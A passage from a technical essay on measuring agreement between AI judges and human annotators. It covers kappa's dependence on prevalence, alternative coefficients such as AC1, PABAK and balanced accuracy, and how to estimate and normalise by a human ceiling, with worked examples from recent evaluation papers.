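*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a scoping review from May 2026, identified 10 studies that reported Cohen's kappa between an AI judge and human experts. The scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. On Landis and Koch's scale, these scores run from "moderate" to "almost perfect", but at least half of the studies fall below 0.800.

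The scores depend heavily on the task. GPT-4o reached 0.88 when it assessed the quality of medical images, but a judge reached only 0.67 on a task with four levels of clinical risk. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but this fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. A verbal label based on the original concepts would therefore be badly misleading about how that judge handles the altered ones.

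The lowest of the 10 scores comes from a study in which DeepSeek-V3 judged educators' dialogues and discharge summaries written for individual patients. The judge agreed with the experts on 80% of items, but kappa was 0.59. The review presents this gap as an example of what happens when one rating dominates, which may be right, but the two figures alone don't establish it. They imply an expected agreement of about 51%, roughly what two evenly used labels would produce. With five labels, one label would need to account for about 70% of the ratings, assuming that the judge and experts had the same label frequencies and spread the remaining ratings evenly. Readers need the label frequencies to know which explanation applies.

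### Medicine: building a better reference standard

Content analysts measure how well coders agree and discard data when agreement is too low. Medical researchers often can't discard the hard cases, because patients with ambiguous scans still need a diagnosis. They commonly try to improve the reference standard instead, meaning the labels that count as correct. One method is to collect several independent opinions and take the majority label. Another is adjudication, in which experts who disagree re-examine the case, usually together, until they settle on a label.

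Adjudication can change the measured accuracy of both the people and the model. Suppose one clinician reads 1,000 photographs of the retina and finds disease in 80. A panel then re-examines all 1,000, confirms those 80, and finds 20 subtle cases the clinician missed. A model flags 110 photographs: 75 of the clinician's 80 cases, 18 of the 20 subtle ones, and 17 that the panel considers healthy.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Kappa |
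|---|---|---|---|
| Model, against the clinician | 96.0% | 94% | 0.77 |
| Model, against the panel | 97.6% | 93% | 0.87 |
| Clinician, against the panel | 98.0% | 80% | 0.88 |

Against the clinician's labels, the model appears to raise 35 false alarms, but the panel finds that 18 of them are real disease. When the same outputs are scored against the panel's labels, the model's kappa rises from 0.77 to 0.87 and crosses the 0.800 limit. By the panel's labels, the clinician also misses a fifth of the cases, which could not be detected while the clinician's own labels were the standard.

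The correction can also lower a model's score. A model trained on the clinician's labels might learn to overlook the same 20 subtle cases, and it would then score well against the clinician's labels but worse against the panel's.

Krippendorff warns against letting coders settle uncertain cases by consensus. Adjudication can still fit the rules of content analysis if researchers collect independent labels and calculate agreement from them before the experts discuss the disputed items. Agreement calculated this way shows how replicable individual judgements are, while reporting it after the discussion would make the task look easier than it is. The adjudicated labels then serve as the standard for the judge.

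Panel discussion doesn't guarantee a correct label. A senior member may persuade the others, and a different panel might settle the same case differently. The only direct way to check whether panels agree is to have a second one adjudicate some of the same items. For a subjective question, such as which of two answers is kinder, the original disagreement may be more informative than the panel's single label.

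### Random errors and patterned errors

A reliability score measures disagreement without showing what kind of errors caused it. Suppose two annotators label evenly split yes-or-no items, and each mislabels a random 10%. They agree on 82% of the items, so kappa is 0.64, which is below Krippendorff's lower limit. Yet a majority vote among three such annotators would be right on 97% of items. Now suppose the annotators mislabel the same 10%, perhaps because they all misread the same kind of sarcasm. Kappa is 1, and adding more annotators who make the same mistake won't correct any of the errors.

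Reidsma and Carletta studied how this difference affects machine learning. Computational linguistics had taken the 0.8 rule from content analysis. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, had urged researchers in the field to adopt kappa, and many came to treat 0.8 as a guarantee of good data. But they were using the labels to train and test classifiers, not to correlate two hand-coded variables, so Krippendorff's reason for the limit no longer applied.

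Reidsma and Carletta simulated a dataset because nobody knows the true labels in a real one. They generated 3,000 items, each with a feature that could take five values and a correct label chosen from five. They varied the strength of the link between feature and label in eight steps, from weak to very strong. They simulated a human coder who made mistakes, producing 200 versions of the coding with kappas from 0 to 1. To calculate each kappa, they added a second simulated coder who made the same number of mistakes.

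Reidsma and Carletta trained a neural network on the coder's labels for 2,000 items and used it to predict labels for the other 1,000. They scored the predictions first against the coder's labels and then against the true labels. With real data, a researcher can make only the first comparison.

When the coder's mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the coder's labels. The usual test, which uses the coder's labels, therefore underestimated the network, because some of its apparent errors were actually the coder's. The network could learn the real relationship even at very low values of kappa, because the mistakes contained no pattern to learn.

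In the other condition, the coder overused the rarest of the five labels, and the network learned to do the same. Its predictions then matched the coder's labels partly because both made the same mistake, so the usual test overestimated the network's performance when kappa was low. With a very strong link between feature and label, this overestimate occurred only when kappa was below about 0.55. With moderate and strong links, it occurred at kappa values that the field considered tolerable. With a weak link, it could occur even when kappa was above 0.8.

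The simulation uses nearly balanced labels and only one type of error at a time, whereas real coders make a mixture of errors, so its exact turning points shouldn't serve as new thresholds. The general pattern is more robust, since Reidsma and Carletta report that using alpha instead of kappa, or changing the size of the dataset, made little difference.

Reward models are exposed to the same problem, because developers often train and test them on preferences from similar groups of annotators. If the annotators tend to favour longer answers regardless of quality, a reward model can learn that tendency and score well on new comparisons from the same group. A judge that never saw the annotators' labels can also score higher if it shares their preference for length. Checking that the annotators agree won't reveal the problem, since a shared preference raises their agreement.

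Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether their labels are associated. Random mistakes should leave no association. If one coder regularly labels rhetorical questions as yes-or-no questions, the same pair of labels will keep recurring. The test can miss patterns, especially when both coders labeled few items. It can't find errors that both coders share, because those items count as agreements. It also doesn't work when the only labels are "yes" and "no", because every disputed item then has one of each. In that case, a researcher can check which coder said "yes" in each dispute. In the earlier table of 100 responses, the person chose "harmful" in all five disputes, which suggests that the judge is systematically more lenient, though five cases are few.

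### Can one cut-off serve every task?

The case for a fixed limit is that it guards against unusable data. Without one, a team that has already paid for its labels has an incentive to accept a kappa of 0.45. With a limit chosen in advance, a team that falls short must rewrite unclear instructions or retrain its annotators before drawing conclusions. A limit also helps protect readers from outside the field, who may not know what a reasonable score is.

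Wong and colleagues argue that fixed limits no longer suit the data that researchers collect. The limits date from a time when two graduate students would typically label a balanced set of texts using detailed guidelines. Now large and varied groups of online workers label subjective material, often with very uneven label frequencies. Agreement on whether online comments are toxic typically falls between 0.2 and 0.4, and agreement in studies of user preference between 0.3 and 0.5. Even careful annotators may be unable to agree much more on such questions. Wong and colleagues propose judging a dataset against a repeat labelling of the same items rather than an absolute scale.

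They also claim that the strict scale has backfired. Several of the most cited datasets in machine learning, including ImageNet and SQuAD, have no reported reliability, and researchers turned to weaker measures such as percent agreement. The examples show that reporting declined, but not that the scale caused it. Cost and the rush to build larger datasets could explain the decline equally well.

The argument against a universal threshold is stronger for AI judges. In the invented preference data, two people had a kappa of only 0.40, so requiring a judge to reach 0.80 against one of them would rule out even a very good judge. On a factual task where experts nearly always agree, a judge with a kappa of 0.80 might be much worse than any of them. However, low human agreement doesn't excuse bad labels, because it can result from careless work as well as from a subjective question, and kappa alone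 is not enough to distinguish the two.

How the labels will be used matters as much as the task. Suppose a team wants to know which of two chatbots produces more harmful responses, and tests both on the same number of prompts. The true rates are 10% for chatbot A and 14% for chatbot B. One judge catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, whichever chatbot wrote them. Its kappa against the truth is 0.70, and it reports rates of 12.5% and 15.5%, which puts the chatbots in the right order. A second judge's only errors are to miss 40% of chatbot B's harmful responses, because B phrases them politely. Its kappa is 0.85, above Krippendorff's higher limit, but it reports rates of 10% and 8.4%, so the team would wrongly conclude that chatbot A produces more harmful responses.

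## Do chance-corrected scores stay comparable when one label is rare?

A judge's kappa depends on how common harmful responses are, as well as on how well the judge recognises them. This makes kappa hard to compare across datasets mainly in safety evaluations, where harmful responses are usually a small minority. Preference pairs are largely unaffected because they usually split evenly.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 against the true labels. It flags 90% of harmful responses and clears 90% of harmless ones, so its accuracy is 0.90 on any mix of the two. Write p for the prevalence of harm and q for the share of responses the judge flags, which is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Expected agreement is p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q). Substituting these into the formula for kappa and simplifying gives

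kappa = 2p(1 − p)J / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.80 for this judge. If half of the responses are harmful, kappa equals J. As harm becomes rarer, the numerator approaches zero, but the denominator never falls below the judge's false-alarm rate of 10%, so kappa approaches zero too.

| Prevalence of harm | Share of flags that are correct | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
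|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.89 |

The same judge can therefore have different kappas on datasets with different prevalence, and a weaker judge on one dataset can score higher than a better judge on another. For example, a weaker judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 has a kappa of 0.60 on a balanced dataset, slightly above the better judge's 0.59 on a dataset where 10% of responses are harmful.

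The low kappa at 1% prevalence reflects a real problem, since most of the judge's flags are wrong. Out of 1,000 responses, the judge catches nine of the ten harmful ones but also flags 99 harmless ones. At this prevalence, kappa depends almost entirely on false alarms. Raising the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 1.00 would lift kappa only from 0.14 to 0.15, whereas raising its specificity from 0.90 to 0.99 would lift it to 0.62. A team that mainly wants to avoid missing harmful responses would learn little from this kappa.

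### Feinstein and Cicchetti's two paradoxes

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti showed that raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa because one label is much more common than the others. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives an example in which two rheumatologists examine 46 radiographs for signs of progression and agree on 38 of them. If they find progression in an average of 37% of the radiographs, kappa is 0.63. If they find it in an average of 80%, kappa is only about 0.45, although they still agree on 38.

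The second paradox is that, for the same observed agreement, kappa can be higher when two raters use the labels in different proportions than when they use them in similar proportions. The earlier example of a judge and a person who agreed on 50 of 100 responses showed this. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves the result for any number of unordered labels.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) separated the two effects. Their prevalence index, PI, is the share of items that both raters call positive minus the share that both call negative. Their bias index, BI, is the difference between the raters' rates of positive labels. Xie gives both definitions. With two labels, these indices link kappa to PABAK, the two-label version of S:

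kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

A larger prevalence index lowers kappa (the first paradox), and a larger bias index raises it (the second). For the rheumatologists, PABAK is 0.65 in both versions and the bias index is close to zero, so the difference between the two kappas comes entirely from PI², which is 0.07 in the first version and 0.37 in the second. Reporting both indices beside kappa shows how much of a low score comes from label imbalance.

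### What a low kappa is evidence of

Some statisticians deny that there is a paradox. Werner Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence does not matter, because it follows directly from the purpose of correcting for chance. Krippendorff, replying to critics in 2013, wrote of "so-called paradoxes". On this view, the score is meant to show whether raters can tell different kinds of item apart. If nearly all the items are alike, the raters have few opportunities to show this, and the score should reflect the lack of evidence.

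In Gwet's example of 125 people, agreement was 94.4% but pi was slightly below zero. The raters agreed on 118 people and found the trait present in every one of them. Two raters who reported the trait in almost everyone without looking could have produced the same table. The blog post *Why kappa?* (2022) makes the same point with a graph of raters who match only by chance. Their observed agreement rises as one label comes to dominate, while their kappa stays at zero.

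The defence is persuasive about what the data can support, but a kappa near zero could have two explanations. The raters may be unable to recognise the rare label, or the dataset may contain too few examples of it to tell. A researcher who wants to study the harmful responses in a dataset can't rely on its labels in either case. A team choosing a judge needs to know which explanation applies, because it should discard a judge that can't recognise harm but do more testing on one that has seen too few harmful responses.

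### Replacements that reward a constant answer

Researchers who distrust kappa when one label is rare often report PABAK or AC1 instead, but both give a high score to a judge that calls every response safe. That can mislead a team choosing between judges. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful, and a team is comparing a judge that always answers "safe" with the judge from the first table.

| | Always answers "safe" | Sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 |
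|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.43 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Accuracy, PABAK and AC1 all rank the useless judge above one that catches 90% of harmful responses.

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small language models judge whether chatbots' answers to patients suggested laboratory tests or a specialist. Few of the answers did. A Llama model and a Qwen model agreed on 96.22% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.000, while an OLMo model and the same Qwen model agreed on 96.24%, with a kappa of 0.375.

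These figures imply that Llama almost never applied the label, while OLMo applied it to about 2.4% of answers and Qwen to 3.8%. About 1.2% of answers received the label from both OLMo and Qwen, roughly 13 times as many as chance would produce. The second pair therefore shows some shared ability to recognise the rare label, unlike the first. Kappa distinguishes the two pairs, but AC1 would be 0.96 for both.

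PABAK also has the weakness that, despite its name, it estimates the kappa raters would have on evenly split labels only if their observed agreement would stay the same. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99 has an accuracy of 0.97 and a PABAK of 0.94 at a prevalence of 5%. On a balanced dataset, its accuracy would drop to about 0.80 and its kappa would be 0.59, because harmful responses, 40% of which it misses, would make up half of the items.

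Vach and Gerke explain in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that the two coefficients compare observed agreement with conceptually different quantities and respond to prevalence in completely different ways. In the first table, AC1 rises from 0.80 to 0.89 as harm becomes rarer, while kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.14. AC1 changes much less than kappa, but it also depends on prevalence.

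### A test against measured reliability

An experiment with human raters supports the other side. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, compared seven coefficients on a task with known answers, in which more than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. They varied the difference between the two longest bars from one pixel to eight, the number of possible answers from two to eight, and the mix of correct answers from 50/50 to 99/1. They then resampled 9,950 pairs of ratings into 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each.

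Zhao and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could estimate how often two people agreed by chance. They reasoned that people guessing between the same two bars will match on the wrong bar as often as on the right one, so chance agreement is twice the share of matches on a wrong answer. They subtracted chance agreement from observed agreement and called the remainder the true reliability. The table shows how well each coefficient predicted true reliability across the 384 sessions and how far off it was on average.

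| Coefficient | Variance in measured reliability explained | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 84% | 0.13 |
| AC1 | 72% | 0.09 |
| S | 69% | 0.10 |
| Perreault and Leigh's index (the square root of S) | 60% | 0.18 |
| Pi, kappa and alpha | 31% | 0.32–0.33 |

Observed agreement, which the other six are meant to improve on, was the best predictor. Pi, kappa and alpha behaved almost identically and were the worst predictors. When the mix of answers changed from 50/50 to 99/1, average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while measured reliability hardly changed, from 0.55 to 0.56. Difficulty affected chance agreement much more than the mix of answers did. Chance agreement averaged 2% in the easiest sessions and 38% in the hardest, and none of the coefficients uses difficulty to estimate it.

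The fall in kappa confirms the derivation above with real raters, whose skill stayed the same while the mix changed. The ranking of the coefficients is less convincing, because they were compared with a measure of reliability that favours observed agreement. Zhao and colleagues defined reliability as observed agreement minus a chance term that averaged only 13 points, so reliability was bound to rise and fall with observed agreement. Even a coefficient calculated with the true amount of chance agreement would not match this measure, because the usual formula also divides by 1 minus chance agreement, which would turn the average reliability of 0.555 into about 0.64.

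The raters also did not know which answer was more common, so they could not default to it when unsure. An AI judge may have learned that most responses are harmless and answer "safe" by default, a behavior the experiment does not reproduce. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that raters' expectations about how common each answer is could change the results, and they propose testing this, including with machine raters. They also caution that the experiment used one visual task and only two raters per session.

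S and AC1 performed well partly because their errors cancelled out. S was too low with two possible answers (averaging 0.40, against a measured reliability of 0.54) and too high with eight (0.64, against 0.58), so its average over all sessions was almost exactly right. Most safety labels have only two values, so a researcher who uses S on them wouldn't benefit from this cancellation.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

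Another response is to score a judge separately on truly positive items and truly negative items, then average the two scores, as *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends. Balanced accuracy is this average, (sensitivity + specificity) / 2. It contains the same information as Youden's J, the J in the derivation above, because J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. A judge that guesses, or gives the same answer every time, has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

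Neither figure depends on prevalence as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. As the derivation showed, J is also the kappa a judge would have on a balanced dataset. It therefore adjusts kappa for prevalence, as PABAK is meant to, but unlike PABAK it doesn't assume that observed agreement would stay the same.

Collot and colleagues give another reason to prefer J when a judge is used to compare how often models misbehave. On average, the difference between two models' reported violation rates equals the true difference multiplied by J. With a J of 0.80, a true gap of five percentage points appears as a gap of four. A later section explains how to correct the reported rates. Collot and colleagues also argue that kappa and alpha measure consistency between raters, which is the wrong quantity when the true labels are known.

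Collot and colleagues give an example of two judges tested on 1,000 responses, of which 83 contained violations. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 other responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and kappa (0.42 against 0.38). A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), and Collot and colleagues regard A as the correct choice.

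A's advantage in comparing models is smaller than its higher J suggests. Suppose two models have violation rates of around 8% that differ by three points, and a team collects 1,000 responses from each. On average, judge A will report a gap of 1.8 points and judge B a gap of 1.5. But A flags more responses, which makes its reported rates noisier. The standard error of the gap is about 1.8 points for A, compared with 1.4 for B, so the team would have about as much trouble detecting the difference with either judge. A is better for a team that wants to miss as few violations as possible, and B is better for one that has to check every flag by hand.

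Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each of which then ranked five models by violation rate. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy on a labeled sample was the best ranker 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. Balanced accuracy's advantage over accuracy grew as violations became rarer. The simulation did not include kappa. It also drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so many simulated judges were worse than any a team would seriously consider.

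A more basic limitation is that sensitivity and specificity require accurate reference labels. When those labels contain errors, balanced accuracy depends on prevalence. Suppose 100 of 2,000 responses are harmful, and a careful person labels each kind of response correctly 95% of the time. The person will mark 95 of the harmful responses as harmful, but also 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones. The judge from the first table, if its errors are unrelated to the person's, will flag about 95 of these 190 responses. Its sensitivity against the person's labels is therefore 0.50 instead of 0.90, and its balanced accuracy is 0.70. On a balanced dataset, the same judge and person would produce a balanced accuracy of 0.86.

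The mix of cases in a dataset can also change a judge's sensitivity. Suppose a judge catches 98% of blatantly harmful responses and 50% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 0.88 on a dataset where four in five harmful responses are blatant, and 0.60 where four in five are subtle. A team that adds obvious attacks to a dataset to get more positive examples therefore raises both the prevalence and the judge's measured sensitivity. Sensitivity also differs between models if one produces subtler violations, and Collot and colleagues note that their argument assumes stable error rates across the models being compared.

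Rare labels make sensitivity hard to measure precisely. If a sample of 1,000 responses contains ten harmful ones and the judge flags nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.60 to 0.98. Sensitivity makes up half of balanced accuracy, so that score is uncertain too.

### Rare labels in recent evaluations

One way to handle a rare label is to report observed agreement beside the chance-corrected score. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judge models yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's responses. They also translated the responses into five other languages and checked whether each judge gave the same answers. In the part of the dataset about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, the chatbot almost never refused to help.

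On that part, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 99.88% consistent about whether a response was a refusal, with an alpha of 0.86. Command-A and Gemma were each 99.89% consistent, with an alpha of 0.00. Each judge gave 1,800 verdicts, on 300 responses in six languages, and a single stray verdict would produce exactly the Command-A and Gemma figures. Gemini's figures would fit about seven "refusal" verdicts, six of them on translations of the same response. The gap between 0.00 and 0.86 may therefore be due to a single response that Gemini consistently called a refusal.

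Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that high agreement with a low alpha reflects the mix of labels rather than reliability, and that only high values of both show consistency. This caution is sensible, but an alpha of zero doesn't show that a judge is inconsistent. On prompts about violence and crime, which the chatbot often refused, alpha for the same question was 0.91 for Command-A and 0.96 for Gemma, so both judges could recognise refusals consistently when there were enough of them.

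Red-teaming, in which testers look for prompts that make a model fail, often produces the opposite imbalance. In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), three AI judges decided whether a small language model had failed on such prompts, and 90–97% of each judge's verdicts were "fail". Pairs of judges agreed on 80–87% of the responses, but their kappas were between −0.05 and −0.11. The tables refer to 45 prompts, but these figures fit the 30 prompts of the paper's pilot study. On 30 prompts, they imply that one judge passed one response, the other two passed three each, and no two judges passed the same response.

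The low kappas correctly reflect that the judges showed no agreement about which responses deserved a pass, but they rest on very little evidence. If the one response that Llama 3.3 70B passed had been among the three that GPT-OSS 120B passed, that pair's kappa would have been 0.47 instead of −0.05. Khandelwal interprets the low kappas as a sign of lopsided labels, not as proof that the judges were independent, and recommends reporting disagreements by type of task. Of the seven responses that split the panel, five involved following instructions, two involved using tools and none involved reasoning. A developer can use this breakdown, but not a single kappa, to see which types of task to examine.

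*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studies whether judges favour answers that display citations. Two annotators checked the quality differences in its test pairs. The paper reports their agreement as PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa, because kappa is known to fall sharply when one label is much more common than the other. On 100 pairs with only slight quality differences, the annotators agreed 96% of the time, and AC1 was 0.96. Both preferred the answer without citations in only one pair. If they were choosing between two labels, as the reported scores suggest, kappa would have been about 0.3.

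On another 100 pairs, with clearer differences, the annotators agreed every time. Both preferred the answer without citations in 91 pairs and neither did in the other nine, so kappa would have been 1. These labels were also heavily imbalanced, which shows that imbalance alone doesn't make kappa collapse. Zhao, Wang and Chen lost a useful contrast by not reporting kappa for this second set, because their main argument rests on it and its labels are much better supported than those of the first.

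The same difficulty affects graded scores when nearly all of them are high. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax law experts rated an AI system's summaries of 28 legal issues on a scale from 1 to 5. For the form of the summaries, they gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Kappa was still −0.11, even with weights that treat small differences as minor. The average ratings imply that one expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave two summaries a 4, and all other ratings were 5s. No summary received a 4 from both experts.

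The experts agreed that the summaries were well written but showed no agreement about which ones were slightly worse. The negative kappa reflects only this lack of agreement. Piccioli and colleagues consider kappa uninformative here and rely on AC2, a version of AC1 for graded scores, which was 0.98. This is evidence that both experts thought highly of the summaries, but it is little evidence that their ratings could identify a bad one. An annotator who gave every summary a 5 without reading it would have had an AC2 of 0.99 with the first expert.

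## How is a human ceiling estimated, and how is a score normalised by it?

Chance correction does not correct for noise in the human labels. Correcting for that noise requires an estimate of the ceiling. Many evaluators use human-human agreement as the ceiling, but it is usually too low.

### Human agreement is not the ceiling

In the earlier dataset, 80% of people favour one answer on every pair. If the popular answer is on the left half the time, expected agreement is 50%. The table adds a perfect predictor, which always picks the popular answer.

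| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 68% | 0.36 |
| Perfect predictor with one person | 80% | 0.60 |
| Perfect predictor with the majority of three | 90% | 0.79 |
| Perfect predictor with the majority of five | 94% | 0.88 |

The last figure is the probability that at least three of five people favour the popular answer. A majority label is less noisy than one person's label, so the ceiling rises with the size of the panel. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) therefore treats scoring against a random annotator and scoring against a majority vote as separate protocols, each with its own ceiling.

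Even an imperfect judge can exceed human-human agreement. If a judge picks the popular answer on 85% of pairs, it agrees with a randomly chosen person 71% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. This is 117% of the human-human kappa. However, a majority vote of three people would pick the popular answer more often than the judge, on 90% of pairs.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed with simulations that a model can agree with an annotator more than two annotators agree with each other, especially when the annotators are noisy. They noted that the opposite was still commonly claimed even though real systems had already disproved it.

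*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 pairs of research reports, each compared by three experts. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper calls a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. The paper's own model reached 65.68%, and the paper concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

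*MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, reports a judge that exceeded the supposed human ceiling. The judge agreed with human annotators on 82.6% of pass-or-fail criteria (kappa 0.63), while the annotators agreed with each other on 79.3% (kappa 0.56). Dividing the judge's kappa by the annotators' kappa gives a normalised score of 113%.

### Correcting for attenuation

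In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to correct a correlation for measurement error, which attenuates (weakens) it. The 80% example is a simple case. If "left" is scored as +1 and "right" as −1, and the sides are balanced, the correlation between two raters is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches, which also equals kappa. Each person's correlation with the popular answer is therefore 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. If two people depart from the popular answer independently, their correlation with each other is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.

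The ceiling of 0.60 is the square root of 0.36 because comparing two people includes human noise twice instead of once.

The same reasoning works for numerical ratings. Suppose each rating is the sum of a part T that all raters share and an independent error E. Two people's ratings have only T in common, so their correlation is Var(T) / Var(T + E), which is the reliability of one rating. A predictor that outputs T itself has the same covariance with a person, Var(T), but a smaller standard deviation because it has no error. Its correlation with that person is the square root of the reliability. Spearman's formula corrects for noise on both sides:

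corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

A judge that gives the same verdict on every run has a reliability of 1, so only the human term remains:

ceiling-normalised kappa = judge-human kappa / √(human-human kappa)

Suppose a judge matches one person on 75% of the pairs in the example. Its kappa is 0.50, and its normalised score is 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. This equals its kappa against the popular answer, which it picks on about 92% of pairs. The correction for chance has to come before the division. Dividing the raw rates gives 75 / 80 = 94%, but a judge that tossed a coin would score 62.5% on that scale.

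Dividing by human-human agreement instead gives 0.50 / 0.36 = 139%. Such percentages mean different things on different datasets because the highest possible value, 1 / √kappa, depends on how well people agree. The maximum is 111% on a dataset where people agree at a kappa of 0.81, and 200% on one where they agree at 0.25. A judge at "110% of human agreement" is therefore almost at the ceiling on the first dataset, but only a little over halfway to it on the second.

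A study that averages several ratings per item needs the reliability of that average, which the Spearman–Brown formula gives as k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) for k ratings that each have reliability r. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the formula to test a classifier that estimates how safe a street looks. The study collected 3,669 ratings of 494 street images, and the classifier's correlation with the average ratings was only 0.262.

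To estimate the ceiling, they repeatedly split each image's raters into two random halves and correlated the halves' averages. The mean correlation was 0.356, which the formula converts to a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of ratings. The ceiling is the square root of that reliability, which is 0.72, although the paper gives 0.737. Either way, the classifier reached a little over a third of the ceiling, so noise in the ratings explains only part of its low score.

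Parkinson and colleagues also calculated that the ceiling would be 0.366 with one rating per image and 0.870 with twenty. The same classifier should therefore have a correlation of about 0.13 with single ratings and 0.31 with averages of twenty. The correlation they measured with single ratings was 0.125. Someone comparing the raw correlations of two such studies could easily conclude that one model is better when the only difference is that its study averaged more ratings per image.

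### What the correction assumes

The correction requires errors to be independent. Mistakes that a judge shares with people inflate its normalised score, just as they inflate raw agreement, and the correction counts mistakes that people share with each other as reliable signal.

This problem remains with majority labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against aggregated human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the true ones. This can be reasonable when the classifier's errors are unrelated to people's, but a judge that always matched the majority label, including when the majority was wrong, would score 100% against those labels.

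In *MSI-Bench*, the annotators saw the judge's written evidence before they labeled each criterion, which may have made their labels agree more with the judge's and with each other's. The published figures give a ceiling of about √0.56 = 0.75, of which the judge reaches 84%, but neither number is reliable if the shared evidence influenced the annotators.

The raters used to estimate the ceiling must also be comparable to those the judge is scored against. Suppose an evaluator measures reliability among crowd workers but scores the judge against an expert. On balanced pairs, each worker's answers correlate with the right answers at 0.40, and the expert's at 0.80. Two workers agree at a kappa of 0.16, whose square root gives an estimated ceiling of 0.40, but the ceiling against the expert is 0.80. A judge with a kappa of 0.60 against the expert would therefore get a normalised score of 1.50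 instead of 0.75.

The evaluator could avoid this mistake by measuring how well the expert agrees with each worker. Each of these kappas would be 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32, which gives the expert's reliability as 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64. The correct ceiling is the square root of that reliability, 0.80.

The last assumption concerns judges that must give a hard verdict, such as "left" or "right", for which the square root is an upper bound on the ceiling. It is exact when items fall into two equally common classes and people mislabel both at the same rate, as in the 80% example. Real datasets mix clear cases with close ones. If everyone agrees on some pairs and splits evenly on the rest, a perfect predictor does no better than a person on either kind, so the ceiling equals human-human agreement.

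For balanced pairs, the ceiling lies between these two extremes. If d is the popular answer's lead on a pair (0.60 when people split 80 to 20), then human-human kappa is the average of d² over all pairs, and the ceiling is the average of d. The ceiling is at least the human-human kappa, because d is never above 1, and at most its square root.

Human-human kappa was 0.428 for the pairs of research reports, so the highest possible accuracy against one expert is between 71.4% and 82.7%. It is 82.7% if that share of experts favours the popular answer on every pair, and 71.4% if all experts agree on 42.8% of pairs and split evenly on the others. Three labels per pair can't narrow this range, because three experts would be unanimous on 57% of pairs in both cases. The observed figure was 57.8%.

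If the paper scores models against the majority of the three experts, the upper end of the range rises to 92%. The model's 65.68% could then be anywhere from 37% to 73% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The agreement figures therefore don't support the conclusion that most of the model's remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs.

With rare labels, the square root of human-human kappa is slightly too high as a ceiling, even when people make errors at the same rate on both classes. If 5% of responses are harmful and people mislabel 5% of each class, human-human kappa is 0.45. Its square root is 0.67, but a perfect predictor would have a kappa of 0.63 against one person.

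These limits are tight enough to settle the comparison between the invented preference pairs and harm labels. The judge had a kappa of 0.44 on both, while human-human kappa was 0.40 on the preference pairs and 0.67 on the harm labels. With the square root of human-human kappa as the ceiling, the judge's normalised scores are 0.70 on the preference pairs and 0.54 on the harm labels.

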